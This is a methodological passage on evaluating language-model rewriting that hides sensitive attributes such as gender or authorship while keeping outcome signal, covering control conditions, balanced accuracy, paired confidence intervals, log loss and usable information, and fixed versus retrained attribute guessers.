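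In other cases, rephrasing alone accounts for a substantial part of the change. *I Am No One* (2026) tested a rewriting method that disguises who wrote a text. The F1 score for identifying the author was 66.45 on the originals, 53.10 after ordinary paraphrasing and 26.02 after the targeted rewriting. Ordinary paraphrasing, which doesn't target the author's style, was therefore enough to produce about a third of the drop.

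Paraphrasing can lower a fixed classifier's score even more. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had language models polish or rephrase texts whose writers had answered questionnaires about themselves. The prompts did not mention hiding anything. Classifiers trained on the originals scored 5 to 9 F1 points lower on the rewritten texts across six kinds of personal trait. For gender, F1 fell from 69.4 to 62.3. Random guessing scored 49.5, so the classifier kept about 64% of its margin over guessing. For age group, F1 fell from 35.1 to 26.0, and guessing scored 24.4, so the classifier kept only about 15% of its margin.

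Part of that loss seems to come from classifiers misjudging the style of the rewritten texts. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the classifiers labelled writers as male and as older more often than before, perhaps because the model's style resembles that of older men. But some evidence of gender did weaken. Women used more words for negative emotions than men in the originals, and this difference was no longer statistically detectable after rewriting. The difference in words about social life remained. Sourati and colleagues did not train classifiers on the rewritten texts, so their scores can't show how much of the loss came from misjudged style.

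An evaluator should run the paraphrase control with both a fixed and a retrained classifier. The control should use the same rewriting model, settings and instructions about format and length, and omit only the request to hide the attribute.

A *deletion control* uses a word list to remove names, honorifics, pronouns and other obviously gendered words, and leaves everything else as the applicant wrote it. If this hides gender as well as the language model's rewrite does and loses less accuracy, the employer doesn't need the language model. Deleting the same number of random words from another copy shows whether the gendered words helped predict the outcome or whether any deletion of that size would have lowered accuracy.

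The evaluator should delete words that reveal the sensitive attribute without leaving markers in their place. If the evaluator replaces each word with a blank, and women's applications contained more gendered words than men's, the number of blanks reveals gender. Neubrander and colleagues analyse this problem for words that define a text's label, such as positive or negative. They prove that deleting such words removes the direct signal for methods that only count words, provided the remaining words don't also carry that signal. If markers replace the words, their pattern can still carry the signal. However, deletion shortens the text and breaks sentences, which may be harder for a language model to handle than for a simple word counter.

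The last control is a *text-free baseline*, which for the invented applications is the chance level of 55%. Loiseau and colleagues used a predictor that guesses at random in proportion to how common each class is. On the invented applications, it would be right only 0.45² + 0.55² ≈ 50.5% of the time, which would make every classifier look slightly better than it is. If the employer's system also uses information from outside the text, such as the job code, the text-free predictor should use it too. Otherwise, accuracy that comes from the job code will appear to come from the application.

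Here is how the controls might come out for the invented employer.

| Version | Fixed classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 92% |
| Paraphrase control | 86% | 92% |
| Deletion control | 90% | 91% |
| Light rewriting | 84% | 90% |
| No text | 55% | 55% |

Rephrasing lowers the fixed classifier's accuracy by six points, and retraining recovers all six. Deleting gendered words lowers accuracy by one point even after retraining, perhaps because the employer invited more men and the classifier had been using gender as a clue. The light rewriting lowers accuracy by one point more than deletion does. The rewriter may have removed proxies that the word list missed, or it may have damaged some real evidence. But one point is only 20 applications out of 2,000, so a difference that small could also be chance.

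### Training on rewritten posts and testing on originals

Training on rewritten text and testing on originals suits organisations that want to share data. A university may be unable to release its students' forum posts but willing to release rewritten ones. Developers could train a tool on the rewritten posts to flag confused students, but the tool would have to work on ordinary posts.

*Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* tests SEAMS, a system that rewrites students' posts to make the writers harder to identify. A language model writes five versions of a post from a bullet-point summary, a template of its structure and similarly written posts by other students. Each version uses a different group of these example posts, and the system picks the version whose style is closest to the average of the five.

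The researchers then trained DistilBERT on 1,000 posts, using either the originals or their rewrites, and tested it on 1,000 other original posts. They did this for three labels:

- **Level of thinking:** which of six levels, from recalling facts upwards, a university student's question reaches.
- **Confusion:** how confused the writer of a post in a Stanford online course seems, on a scale from 1 to 7.
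- **Subject:** which of ten Stack Exchange sites, such as biology or economics, a question comes from.

The table shows the score after training on rewrites minus the score after training on originals. For level of thinking and for subject, the score is F1 averaged over the classes. For confusion, it is R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions explain, multiplied by 100. The margins show how much the results varied over five repetitions.

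| Rewriting method | Level of thinking | Confusion | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | −1.8 ± 0.5 | −0.3 ± 2.0 | −0.1 ± 0.6 |
| SEAMS with a single version | −2.5 ± 3.4 | −1.0 ± 1.9 | 0.0 ± 1.0 |
| DP-Prompt, which paraphrases the post | −0.4 ± 1.0 | −1.1 ± 1.2 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |
| Written from summary and template | −3.1 ± 0.8 | −3.0 ± 2.4 | 0.0 ± 0.8 |
| Written from summary alone | −5.6 ± 2.1 | −10.1 ± 4.1 | −1.9 ± 2.1 |

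For SEAMS, only the loss on level of thinking is clearly larger than the variation between repetitions. The result for confusion is consistent with no loss, but also with a loss of two points. The methods differ little on subject, as with product category in the Amazon reviews. They differ clearly on confusion, because students express it largely through tone, which a bullet-point summary drops.

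A language model assigned the level-of-thinking labels, and experts agreed with 88 of the 100 they checked. A classifier can therefore score well partly by reproducing that model's mistakes.

Testing on original posts can also miss information lost in rewriting. Suppose a rewriter deletes the key sentence from every fifth post. A classifier trained on the rewritten posts could still learn to recognize confusion from the other four fifths, and the original test posts would still contain all their key sentences. But a teacher who had only the rewritten posts would miss the confused students whose key sentences were deleted. To test whether the rewritten posts are enough for that teacher, the test posts have to be rewritten too.

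Neubrander and colleagues train on masked text and test on full text for a different reason. They want a model that never learns to rely on the masked words, and they don't want the pattern of masks to reveal the answer at test time. A classifier trained on applications without "Mrs." or "she" similarly can't learn that those words go with rejection. It scores 88% instead of 92% on the invented originals, and some of that four-point difference may come from not using gender.

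### Different classifiers find different signals

The student-post researchers repeated their test with simpler classifiers trained on two kinds of embedding, one that mainly represents a post's meaning and one that mainly represents its style. For predicting level of thinking, training on DP-Prompt's paraphrases changed the meaning-based classifier's score by +1.2 ± 2.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The style-based classifier's score fell by 16.7 ± 1.8 points, from only 29.8. The score of DistilBERT, which could use both meaning and style, fell by 0.4 points.

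The same paraphrases can look harmless or very damaging depending on the classifier. DP-Prompt tends to make posts more formal, so a style-based classifier is trained on formal posts and tested on informal originals. The drop in performance may therefore reflect the unfamiliar style as well as lost signal. The change in style hardly matters for predicting the level of thinking, because the meaning of the post is enough.

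A more complex classifier doesn't always detect more of the signal left in rewritten text. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), classifiers predicted which of seven language models had written a passage. On the original passages, a classifier based on word counts scored 98.7%, and DistilRoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task, scored 96.0%. On passages rewritten to change their style, the word-count classifier scored 29.0% and DistilRoBERTa scored 9.4%. If the seven models were equally common, guessing would score about 14%. An evaluator who had used only DistilRoBERTa might have concluded that no usable signal was left.

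A low score from one classifier does not rule out a signal, because another classifier might find it. A high score on held-out text shows that the signal is there, provided the evaluator did not try dozens of classifiers and report only the best score. It is sensible to run at least one word-count classifier and one trained language model, and to choose the main one before looking at any results. If the employer already knows which kind it will use, that should be the main one.

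An evaluator can also ask a large language model to predict the outcome without training it on any applications. Rephrasing may affect such a model less, because its training data already covers many styles of writing. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, asked eleven models whether a table or figure supported a scientific claim, before and after another model had reworded the claim. Correcting the grammar or improving the flow left accuracy mostly stable. When the evidence contradicted the claim, more cautious wording made all eleven models 2 to 9 percentage points more likely to call it supported. This is partly reasonable, because "roughly 30%" is harder to refute than "30%", and the shift in confidence seldom changed the final answer. Predictions of interview decisions may be less robust, since many applicants are borderline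 and a small shift could reverse the prediction.

The prompt has to instruct the model to predict the outcome. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (2024) instead gives a model the anonymised text and the correct label, and has it rate how confidently the text can be linked to that label. This rating can guide a rewriter, but it is a poor test of whether the text still predicts the outcome. A model told that an applicant was invited may give reasons for the invitation from almost any application, and might have given reasons for a rejection just as easily. The method also allows the task model itself to do the scoring, which avoids this problem.

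An original-text baseline is as necessary for prompted models as for trained ones. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) ran its full evaluation on unmodified texts and found that the usefulness score for a set of medical questions was 64.0 out of 100 before anonymisation. Without that baseline, a score of 60 on the rewritten text could be mistaken for a loss of 40 points when the actual loss would be 4.

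The same language model shouldn't both rewrite the texts and predict the outcome, because it may handle its own phrasing unusually well. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which tested whether a writer's first language still shows after rewriting, kept these roles separate. A classifier built on Google's Gemma judged the abstracts rewritten by Alibaba's Qwen, a classifier built on Qwen judged those rewritten by Gemma, and both judged those rewritten by GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues tried a second rewriter on part of their data and found broadly similar shifts in confidence. For the invented employer, a second rewriter would show whether the two points lost after retraining come from hiding gender or from how one particular model rewrites text.

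## Scoring the change in accuracy and confidence

A classifier's accuracy can rise while it gets worse at telling cases apart. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 letters recommending doctors for a US training programme in anaesthesiology, 69% of them about men. They replaced names with markers and changed explicitly male words to their female counterparts, so every applicant became "she". They then trained language models to guess the applicant's gender from the remaining text, masked the words that most revealed gender, and retrained the models. After this masking, the accuracy of one model, Llama 2, rose from 61.2% to 69.0%.

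Masking cues raised Llama 2's accuracy at detecting gender, but the model had nearly stopped distinguishing the two groups. Always answering "male" would match its 69% accuracy and its other scores. Here the classifier predicts the sensitive attribute, but the arithmetic is the same when a classifier predicts an outcome.

### Scores that count both classes

Two scores expose the problem, and both start from how a classifier does on each class separately. *Recall* is the share of a class's cases that the classifier gets right. *Precision* is the share of its predictions of a class that are correct. F1, which combines the two, is high only if both are:

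F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for the classes. *Balanced accuracy*, also called macro recall, is the average of their recalls. A predictor that always answers "male" has a recall of 100% for men and 0% for women, so its balanced accuracy is 0.500. Its F1 is 0.817 for men and 0 for women, so its macro F1 is 0.408. Llama 2 had exactly this balanced accuracy and macro F1 after the extra masking.

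Before the extra masking, the small model DistilBERT predicted gender with 63.3% accuracy, which Alexander and colleagues describe as well above chance, but always answering "male" would score 69%. DistilBERT correctly classified 40% of the women's letters and 74% of the men's, a balanced accuracy of about 57%. On a test set of roughly 900 letters, that is too far above 50% to be luck, so some trace of gender did survive, although accuracy doesn't show it. After the extra masking, DistilBERT and a third model, RoBERTa, still had balanced accuracies of 56% and 57%. Llama 2's collapse is therefore better evidence about its training than about how well the masking hid gender.

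A rare outcome causes the same trouble. Suppose an employer invites only 200 of 2,000 applicants. A classifier reading the originals correctly identifies 100 of the 200 and wrongly picks out 90 of the other 1,800, so its accuracy is 90.5%. After rewriting, a retrained classifier predicts that nobody is invited and scores 90.0%. Accuracy falls by half a percentage point, but balanced accuracy falls from 72.5% to 50%, which is chance level.

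Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer balanced accuracy to macro F1 because it does not depend on how common each class is. They compare two classifiers on 1,000 texts, of which 83 break a rule. The first finds 63 of the 83 and raises 133 false alarms, while the second finds 47 and raises 69. The second has the higher macro F1, 0.71 to 0.68, but the first has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. They want to estimate how often different systems break rules, and the first classifier is better for that. Someone who has to deal with every false alarm might reasonably choose the second, which makes 105 mistakes instead of 153. Plain accuracy is worth reporting alongside either score.

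Balanced accuracy has another advantage: with two classes, any predictor that ignores the text has an expected score of 50%. The macro F1 of such a predictor varies with how often it predicts each class. For the invented employer, which invited 45% of its applicants, rejecting everyone gives a macro F1 of 0.35, while guessing at random in proportion to the classes gives about 0.50. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) traces this to the formula, which gives a classifier a higher score partly for predicting each class as often as it occurs.

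Macro F1 has two formulas. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) points out that some people average the F1 scores, as above, while others average precision and recall first and then combine them. The results can differ by as much as 0.5. For example, suppose only one of 1,000 applicants was invited, and a classifier predicts "invited" for everyone except one rejected applicant. The classifier is right only twice, but the first formula gives 0.002 and the second gives 0.50. An evaluator who reports macro F1 should say which formula the software uses.

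### Counting the predictions that changed

Accuracy is a reasonable score for the invented employer's data because the classes are nearly equal in size. Light rewriting lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy from 92% to 90%, a net loss of 40 correct predictions in 2,000. Both tests use the same applicants, so the evaluator can also count how many individual predictions changed.

| | Right after rewriting | Wrong after rewriting | Total |
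|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 1,750 | 90 | 1,840 |
| **Wrong before** | 50 | 110 | 160 |
| **Total** | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |

Rewriting turned 90 correct predictions into mistakes and corrected 50 mistakes. Writing b for the 90, c for the 50 and n for the 2,000, the loss and its uncertainty are:

- loss = (b − c) / n = 2.0 points
- standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 0.59 points
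- 95% interval = 2.0 ± 1.96 × 0.59, or about 0.8 to 3.2 points

If the evaluator could repeat the test on many fresh samples of applicants, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true loss. Both scores come from the same applicants, and treating them as if they came from separate groups would give a wider interval, about 0.2 to 3.8 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" because it requires no extra data.

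A test of whether the loss could be zero uses a slightly different standard error, as *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* explains. For paired yes-or-no results, this standard error leaves out the (b − c)²/n term. The loss is about 3.4 standard errors from zero with or without that term, so the lower accuracy is very unlikely to come from the choice of applicants.

If the loss is 0.8 to 3.2 points out of the original 37, then between about 91% and 98% of the outcome signal was retained. This range treats the 37 as exact. A better method is to draw 2,000 applicants at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculate the whole ratio, and do this a few thousand times to see how much the ratio varies.

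The net loss of 40 also hides how many applicants the rewriting affected. The prediction went from right to wrong for 90 people and from wrong to right for 50, so it changed for 140 people, or 7% of applicants. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports the same cancellation between language models and their compressed versions. Across 1,707 comparisons, the typical share of answers that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. An employer that uses the classifier to screen people should want to see both counts, not only the difference.

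None of these intervals accounts for random variation in training the classifier or rewriting the text. Singh tested two compression methods, tuning them on five different samples of text. In five of eight settings, which method did better depended on the sample. An evaluator can check for similar variation by rewriting the applications more than once and retraining the classifier from different random starting points.

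### Showing that a loss is small

Suppose the employer decided before the test to accept any loss below 3 points. The measured loss is 2 points, but the 95% interval extends to 3.2, so a true loss of 3.1 points would be consistent with the data. The test has established that accuracy fell, but not that it fell by less than 3 points.

This verdict depends on which confidence interval must lie inside the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) requires the whole 95% interval to fit. Singh uses a standard procedure equivalent to requiring this of the 90% interval, which here runs from 1.03 to 2.97 points and just fits. If one more application had gone from right to wrong, that interval would also have extended past 3 points. The evaluator should choose the margin and the interval before seeing any results, because with numbers like these the evaluator could otherwise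 justify either verdict by choosing them afterwards.

Testing more applications would give a clearer result, but the employer may not have enough. Singh gives a formula for the number needed for an 80% chance of passing. If 7% of predictions change and the true loss in accuracy is zero, about 480 applications are enough for a 3-point margin under the 90% rule. If the true loss is 2 points, about 4,300 are needed, because the test must distinguish a 2-point loss from a 3-point loss.

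Small tests can lead to the opposite mistake of dismissing a loss because it isn't significant. With 200 applications instead of 2,000, the same rates of change would mean 9 predictions going from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. The loss is still 2 points, but the 95% interval runs from a gain of 1.7 to a loss of 5.7. The difference is "not significant" because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a loss of 5 points, which would remove about an eighth of the outcome signal. A result that isn't significant means only that the test couldn't rule out zero, which is more likely when the test uses few applications.

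Researchers often make this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and co-authors of 88 studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, researchers claimed equivalence because a test had failed to find a difference. The problem persists. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and found that researchers had not stated in advance, for any of them, how large a difference would still count as equal.

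### When predictions stay right but become less certain

Suppose a classifier gives an applicant whom the employer invited a 95% chance of an invitation, but only 60% after the text is rewritten. The prediction is still correct, so accuracy is unchanged, but the rewriting may have removed much of the information that supported the 95% estimate.

*Log loss* registers the change. For each applicant, it takes the probability that the classifier gave to what actually happened:

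log loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

For this applicant, the loss rises from −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 to −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51. A confident mistake produces a much larger loss. If the employer had rejected the applicant after the classifier gave a 95% chance of an invitation, the loss would be −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0.

The cautious rewording that Wu and colleagues tested shifted models' confidence in scientific claims but seldom changed their verdicts. Most of the probabilities began close to 0 or 1, and a shift of 0.03 to 0.05 rarely moves such a prediction past 0.5.

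The score also depends on how the evaluator obtains the probabilities. Wu and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times and used the share of "supported" answers as the probability. That is sensible for measuring average shifts, but if a model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the correct answer gets a probability of 0 and the log loss is infinite. The evaluator can instead read probabilities directly from the model, if it provides them, or use the *Brier score*, which averages the squared gap between the probability and the outcome and is always finite.

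A rise in log loss has two possible causes. The classifier may have less evidence, or it may have as much as before and state its confidence badly. A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen. Of the applicants to whom it gives an 80% chance, the employer should have invited about 80%. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use a known result that splits log loss into two parts:

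log loss = calibration error + refinement error

Calibration error is the part of the log loss that relabelling the probabilities could remove, for example by changing every "60%" to "80%" if 80% of those applicants get invited. Refinement error is what remains after the best possible relabelling, because the classifier can't separate the classes any better. To estimate both, the evaluator fits a correction on some labelled applications, applies it to others and measures the log loss again. The drop in log loss estimates the calibration error, and the remaining log loss estimates the refinement error.

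The usual correction, *temperature scaling*, has only one adjustable number. With two classes, it raises the odds to a chosen power. With a power of 2, a probability of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) becomes 69%, and 75% becomes 90%. No probability crosses 50%, so accuracy stays the same. The applicants also keep their order, so AUC stays the same. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes that temperature scaling also leaves refinement unchanged, so any improvement in log loss comes from better calibration.

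Calibration does not measure how useful the text is. A predictor that gives each of the invented applicants a 45% chance is perfectly calibrated, even though it uses no information from their applications. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models as judges, relies mainly on log loss and the Brier score and treats calibration error as a secondary check.

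### From log loss to usable information

The 45% predictor supplies the chance level for log loss. No predictor that ignores the text can do better on average, and its log loss is the *label entropy*:

−0.45 ln 0.45 − 0.55 ln 0.55 ≈ 0.688

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define *usable information* as the amount by which reading the text can lower this figure:

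usable information = label entropy − lowest log loss achievable with the text

The lowest log loss is the lowest that any classifier in a stated family can achieve, such as the family of classifiers based on word counts. If the family includes every possible predictor, the measure equals mutual information. Restricting the family makes the measure practical. An encrypted application mathematically contains as much information as the original, but no ordinary classifier can use any of it. Decrypting the application creates usable information, and a rewriter can do the same by spelling out what the original only implied.

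Suppose the classifier's log loss on the invented applications is 0.22 before the light rewriting and 0.35 after it, with retraining. Then:

- before: 0.688 − 0.22 = 0.468
- after: 0.688 − 0.35 = 0.338
- share remaining: 0.338 / 0.468 ≈ 72%

The retained outcome signal based on accuracy was 95%. This differs from the figure based on confidence because many predictions that stayed correct became less certain. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) also found that accuracy is only loosely correlated with usable information. If the employer only needs a yes or a no, 95% is the relevant figure. But if it sends uncertain cases to a human recruiter, the loss of confidence could mean a lot more work.

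An evaluator can calculate the same quantity for one applicant. If the classifier gives an invited applicant only a 30% chance of being invited, that applicant's information is −ln 0.45 + ln 0.30 ≈ −0.41. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains, a negative value means that the classifier's prediction would have been better without the text. The evaluator can then sort applicants by how far their value fell after rewriting and read the applications with the largest drops first.

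### Lost evidence or unfamiliar style

The 72% is probably too low. A calibrated classifier that is right 90% of the time can't have a log loss above 0.325, which it would reach if every prediction had a confidence of exactly 90%. So at least 0.025 of the 0.35 comes from miscalibration. Recalibrating the classifier shows the full amount, and comparing a fixed classifier with a retrained one shows how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar wording. The results might look like this, again with invented figures.

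| Text and classifier | Accuracy | Log loss | Log loss after recalibration | Information remaining after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 100% |
| Light rewriting, fixed classifier | 84% | 0.52 | 0.41 | 58% |
| Light rewriting, retrained classifier | 90% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 83% |

The fixed classifier's log loss is 0.30 higher on the rewritten applications than on the originals. Recalibrating its predictions on both sets removes 0.10 of that gap, which came from confidence on the wrong scale. Retraining removes another 0.12, which arose because the fixed classifier wasn't trained on the new wording. The remaining 0.08 is the best estimate of lost evidence. Without recalibration or retraining, the evaluator would have concluded that only 36% of the information survived, rather than 83%.

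Even the 0.08 loss may not all come from hiding gender. If a classifier retrained on the paraphrase control also ends up at 0.29, ordinary rephrasing explains the loss. A stronger classifier might also recover some of it, since usable information is defined by the best classifier in the family, and the evaluator has only the one that training produced. An average over all applicants can also hide a small loss for men and a large one for women, which would show up only in separate scores for each group.

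The evaluator has to fit the correction on labelled rewritten applications kept out of both the training and the test data. A correction fitted on the originals helps only partly. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured this by altering texts in simple ways, such as putting them in capitals. Capitals raised one model's average calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on ordinary text reduced it to 0.169, and one fitted on text in capitals reduced it to 0.116.

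Temperature scaling can also be too simple for rewritten text, because it moves probabilities towards or away from 50% but can't correct a classifier that leans towards one answer. Sourati and colleagues found that their fixed classifiers predicted "Democrat" more often after a language model had polished the texts, even when the writer was a Republican. If rewriting makes every applicant sound a little more senior, a fixed classifier might predict too many invitations. *Platt scaling* can correct this by fitting a second number that moves all the odds up or down together. Because this can move some applicants across the 50% line, the evaluator should recalculate accuracy afterwards.

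### One number for outcome and attribute

Evaluators comparing many rewriting methods are often tempted to combine the outcome score and the attribute score. Meisenbacher and colleagues did so with *relative gain*, in their 2025 study of differentially private rewriting, which adds random noise to limit what the output can reveal about the input. Their formula subtracts one retained share from the other:

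relative gain = (outcome score after − chance) / (outcome score before − chance) − (attribute score after − chance) / (attribute score before − chance)

Each fraction uses the chance level for its own task. A perfect rewrite scores 1 − 0 = 1, while an untouched text and an empty one both score 0.

The relative gain also depends on how the classifier was trained, as two rewritten versions of the Trustpilot reviews show. DP-BART adds noise to a language model's internal representation of the review. PrivFill, the researchers' own method, deletes one sentence at a time and has a language model fill the gap from the surrounding text, without adding noise. In the paper, both methods have a relative gain of 1.87 when a fixed classifier guesses the reviewer's gender. When the classifier has trained on rewritten reviews, DP-BART scores 1.71 and PrivFill scores 0.94. PrivFill had left signs of gender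 that the fixed classifier missed but a classifier trained on rewritten reviews could learn to detect.

Scores above 1 should be a warning, since they require either more outcome signal than the original text had or attribute guesses that are worse than chance. In this paper, the cause seems to be that the chance levels and the classifier scores use different kinds of F1. The chance level for gender is 66.67, but the retrained gender classifier scored exactly 58.09 on three of the rewritten versions. That is the percentage of test reviews that men wrote, so always answering "male" would give the same score if F1 is calculated over all cases together, which makes it equal to accuracy. The paper's chance levels fit an F1 calculated for one class only. The comparison is easier to interpret when the chance levels and the scores use the same F1.

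| | DP-BART | PrivFill |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome signal kept (positive or negative review) | 81% | 88% |
| Gender signal left, fixed classifier | 10% | 14% |
| Gender signal left, retrained classifier | 16% | 52% |
| Relative gain, fixed classifier | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Relative gain, retrained classifier | 0.65 | 0.36 |

The ranking is the same, but the rows above the relative gain show why. PrivFill preserves slightly more outcome signal but also leaves three times as much gender signal for a classifier that has learned its style.

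The mismatch does more harm on the Yelp reviews, where the attribute is the author's identity. The paper's chance level for the outcome is 96.65, above the 95.03 that the classifier scored on the original reviews. This makes both the numerator and the denominator of the outcome fraction negative, so a worse outcome score produces a higher relative gain. The best result against a fixed classifier, 2.13, came from a version with an outcome score of 93.52. Almost exactly that percentage of the test reviews were positive, so the classifier probably labeled every review positive. With a matching chance level, that version's relative gain is about 0.

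The same correction applies to this paper's figures in the first section. The Yelp classifier did learn something from the original reviews, beating constant guessing by 1.5 points. The 71% for one Trustpilot rewriting assumes a chance level of 96.68, which the paper's results table implies, but only 92.0% of the test reviews were positive. With 92.0 as the chance level, that rewriting kept 6.73 of the 7.57 points above chance, or about 89%. A chance level is only meaningful if it uses the same formula as the score, and the surest way to do that is to run a constant predictor through the scoring code.

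Even with the right chance levels, relative gain gives equal weight to the shares of the outcome signal and the attribute signal that remain. A rewriting that keeps 40% of the outcome signal and hides gender completely scores 0.4, as does one that keeps all of the outcome signal and 60% of the gender signal. A hospital that needs the notes to treat patients could not use the first, while the second would break an employer's promise of anonymous hiring.

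## Measuring how much of the sensitive attribute remains

An outcome score measures only how much of the outcome signal the rewriting kept. Light rewriting kept about 95% of it in the invented applications, but leaving every application unedited would keep 100% without hiding anyone's gender. The evaluator therefore needs a second score for how well someone can still work out each applicant's gender. Both scores must come from the same rewritten texts, because most rewriters have a setting, such as a noise level or the number of words to delete, that improves one score while worsening the other. If the evaluator predicts interviews from a lightly edited version and gender from a heavily edited one, both scores can be correct even though no version of the applications achieves both.

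Merging the two scores doesn't solve this. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) tested 30 ways of scrambling online reviews, each at three strengths. Relative gain, the combined score from the previous section, rose on average as the protection got weaker. The researchers suggest that the outcome half of the formula may outweigh the other half.

The two scores also limit each other when the outcome is related to the attribute. The invented employer invited 60% of the men and 30% of the women. Suppose a classifier reading the rewritten applications predicts those decisions with 90% accuracy, and its errors are equally common in every group. It then predicts an invitation for 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the men and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of the women. Guessing "man" for each predicted invitation and "woman" for each predicted rejection is correct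 for 58% of the men and 66% of the women, or 62% overall. So no rewriting of these 2,000 applications can keep gender guesses at 50% accuracy while allowing 90% accuracy on the decisions. This conflict disappears on the balanced set of 1,200, where men and women have the same invitation rate.

### Four kinds of guesser

A *guesser* is whatever tries to predict the sensitive attribute from a text. An evaluator can use four kinds:

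1. **A fixed guesser.** Use a fixed classifier, as for the outcome, but train it to predict gender.
2. **A retrained guesser.** Train that classifier on rewritten applications instead.
3. **A prompted language model.** Give a model each rewritten application and ask for the applicant's gender, without training it on any applications.
4. **Human readers.** Ask people the same question, ideally people who do the job for which the text is intended.

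Privacy researchers call the first two the *static* and the *adaptive* attacker. Anyone with access to the rewriter can train an adaptive attacker by running the rewriter on texts whose writers they already know. *A Systematic Exploration* trained both attackers on 90% of the reviews and tested them on the other 10%, and used the same type of language model to predict whether a review was positive. Using the same type of model is sensible, because pairing a strong outcome classifier with a weak attacker would make the rewriting look more successful than it was.

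Each guesser should also be tested on the original applications. If it can't identify gender there, its failure on the rewritten ones is not evidence that the rewriting removed gender.

### Why a failed fixed guesser proves little

A fixed guesser has learned which words go with which gender in ordinary applications. If "Mrs." and "she" were its main clues and the rewriter deletes them, its score will fall to near chance even if other clues remain. It also has not learned any patterns that the rewriter introduces, because it was trained on unedited text. For example, Duong and colleagues found that their editing program blacked out some feminine pronouns more often than masculine ones. A guesser retrained on the rewritten text could learn that pattern.

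In a 2025 study, Meisenbacher and colleagues measured the difference on Yelp reviews by ten people, where the guesser had to name each review's author. They used F1, multiplied by 100 here.

| Version of the reviews | Fixed guesser | Retrained guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| DP-Prompt, more noise | 17.1 | 19.0 |
| DP-BART, more noise | 21.9 | 42.2 |
| DP-BART, less noise | 17.0 | 61.1 |
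| PrivFill, without noise | 24.9 | 70.8 |

DP-BART with less noise hides authors best of the nine versions in the study when measured with the fixed guesser, but a guesser retrained on its output scores 61.1. The fixed guesser also ranks DP-BART with more noise as less private than DP-BART with less noise, although adding noise should make authors harder to identify. Retraining reverses that order. It also shows that DP-Prompt hides authors far better than DP-BART with less noise, though the two looked equally private when scored with the fixed guesser.

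Retraining doesn't always produce the stronger guesser. On the noisier DP-BART version of emails by 28 employees of the energy company Enron, the fixed guesser scored 13.6 and the retrained one 11.3. Badly garbled text may give the retrained guesser too little to learn from. It is worth running both guessers and using the higher score.

### Asking a language model

A prompted model needs no labelled training texts, and it may recognise clues that are too rare for a small training set. However, its score depends on how the evaluator prompts it. Duong and colleagues examined this by keeping the rewritten texts fixed and changing the test. They used 1,249 medical case descriptions, 144 court judgments and 281 social-media posts, and compared different ways of editing them.

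The choice of guesser mattered most. The researchers made 504 comparisons between versions of the texts using models from different families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen). Changing the family changed the conclusion in 124 of them. In 119 of these, a difference between two versions became or stopped being statistically clear, and in the other five the order reversed. For the court judgments, the researchers measured less leakage with GPT and Qwen when the editor replaced revealing words with neutral ones than when it blacked them out, but more with Llama. The differences were small, between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a report based on one family would have drawn a firm conclusion that results from another contradict.

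A model can also answer about the wrong person. Court judgments name several people, and Duong and colleagues asked about each in turn. Before their editing, the AUC for sex was 0.98 for the first person named in each judgment and 0.32 for everyone else, because the model tended to give the other people the first person's sex. Pooling everyone gave 0.53, which would suggest that the texts hid sex well, even though they revealed the first person's sex almost perfectly. Police reports and clinical notes have the same problem, since an officer, a victim or a relative may be easier to identify than the person being studied.

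When the researchers asked models for a person's sex without supplying any text, the answers often depended on which option came first, so an evaluator should ask in both orders and average the results. Some models decline to answer, and how the researchers handled these refusals determined whether one editing method was detectably more private than another. The model that guesses the attribute should not also supply the correct answers, but GPT-4o-mini did both for the medical cases.

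Running the test both with and without a description of the rewriting rule in the prompt also helps. In the first section, this showed that the version with every sex cue swapped still revealed sex. That version ranked as the most private of eight by the uninformed model's accuracy, but sixth by how far its AUC was from 0.5 in either direction. For every other edited version of the medical cases, the model inferred less when it was told the rules, so knowing them doesn't always make a model better at guessing.

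### Clues that add up

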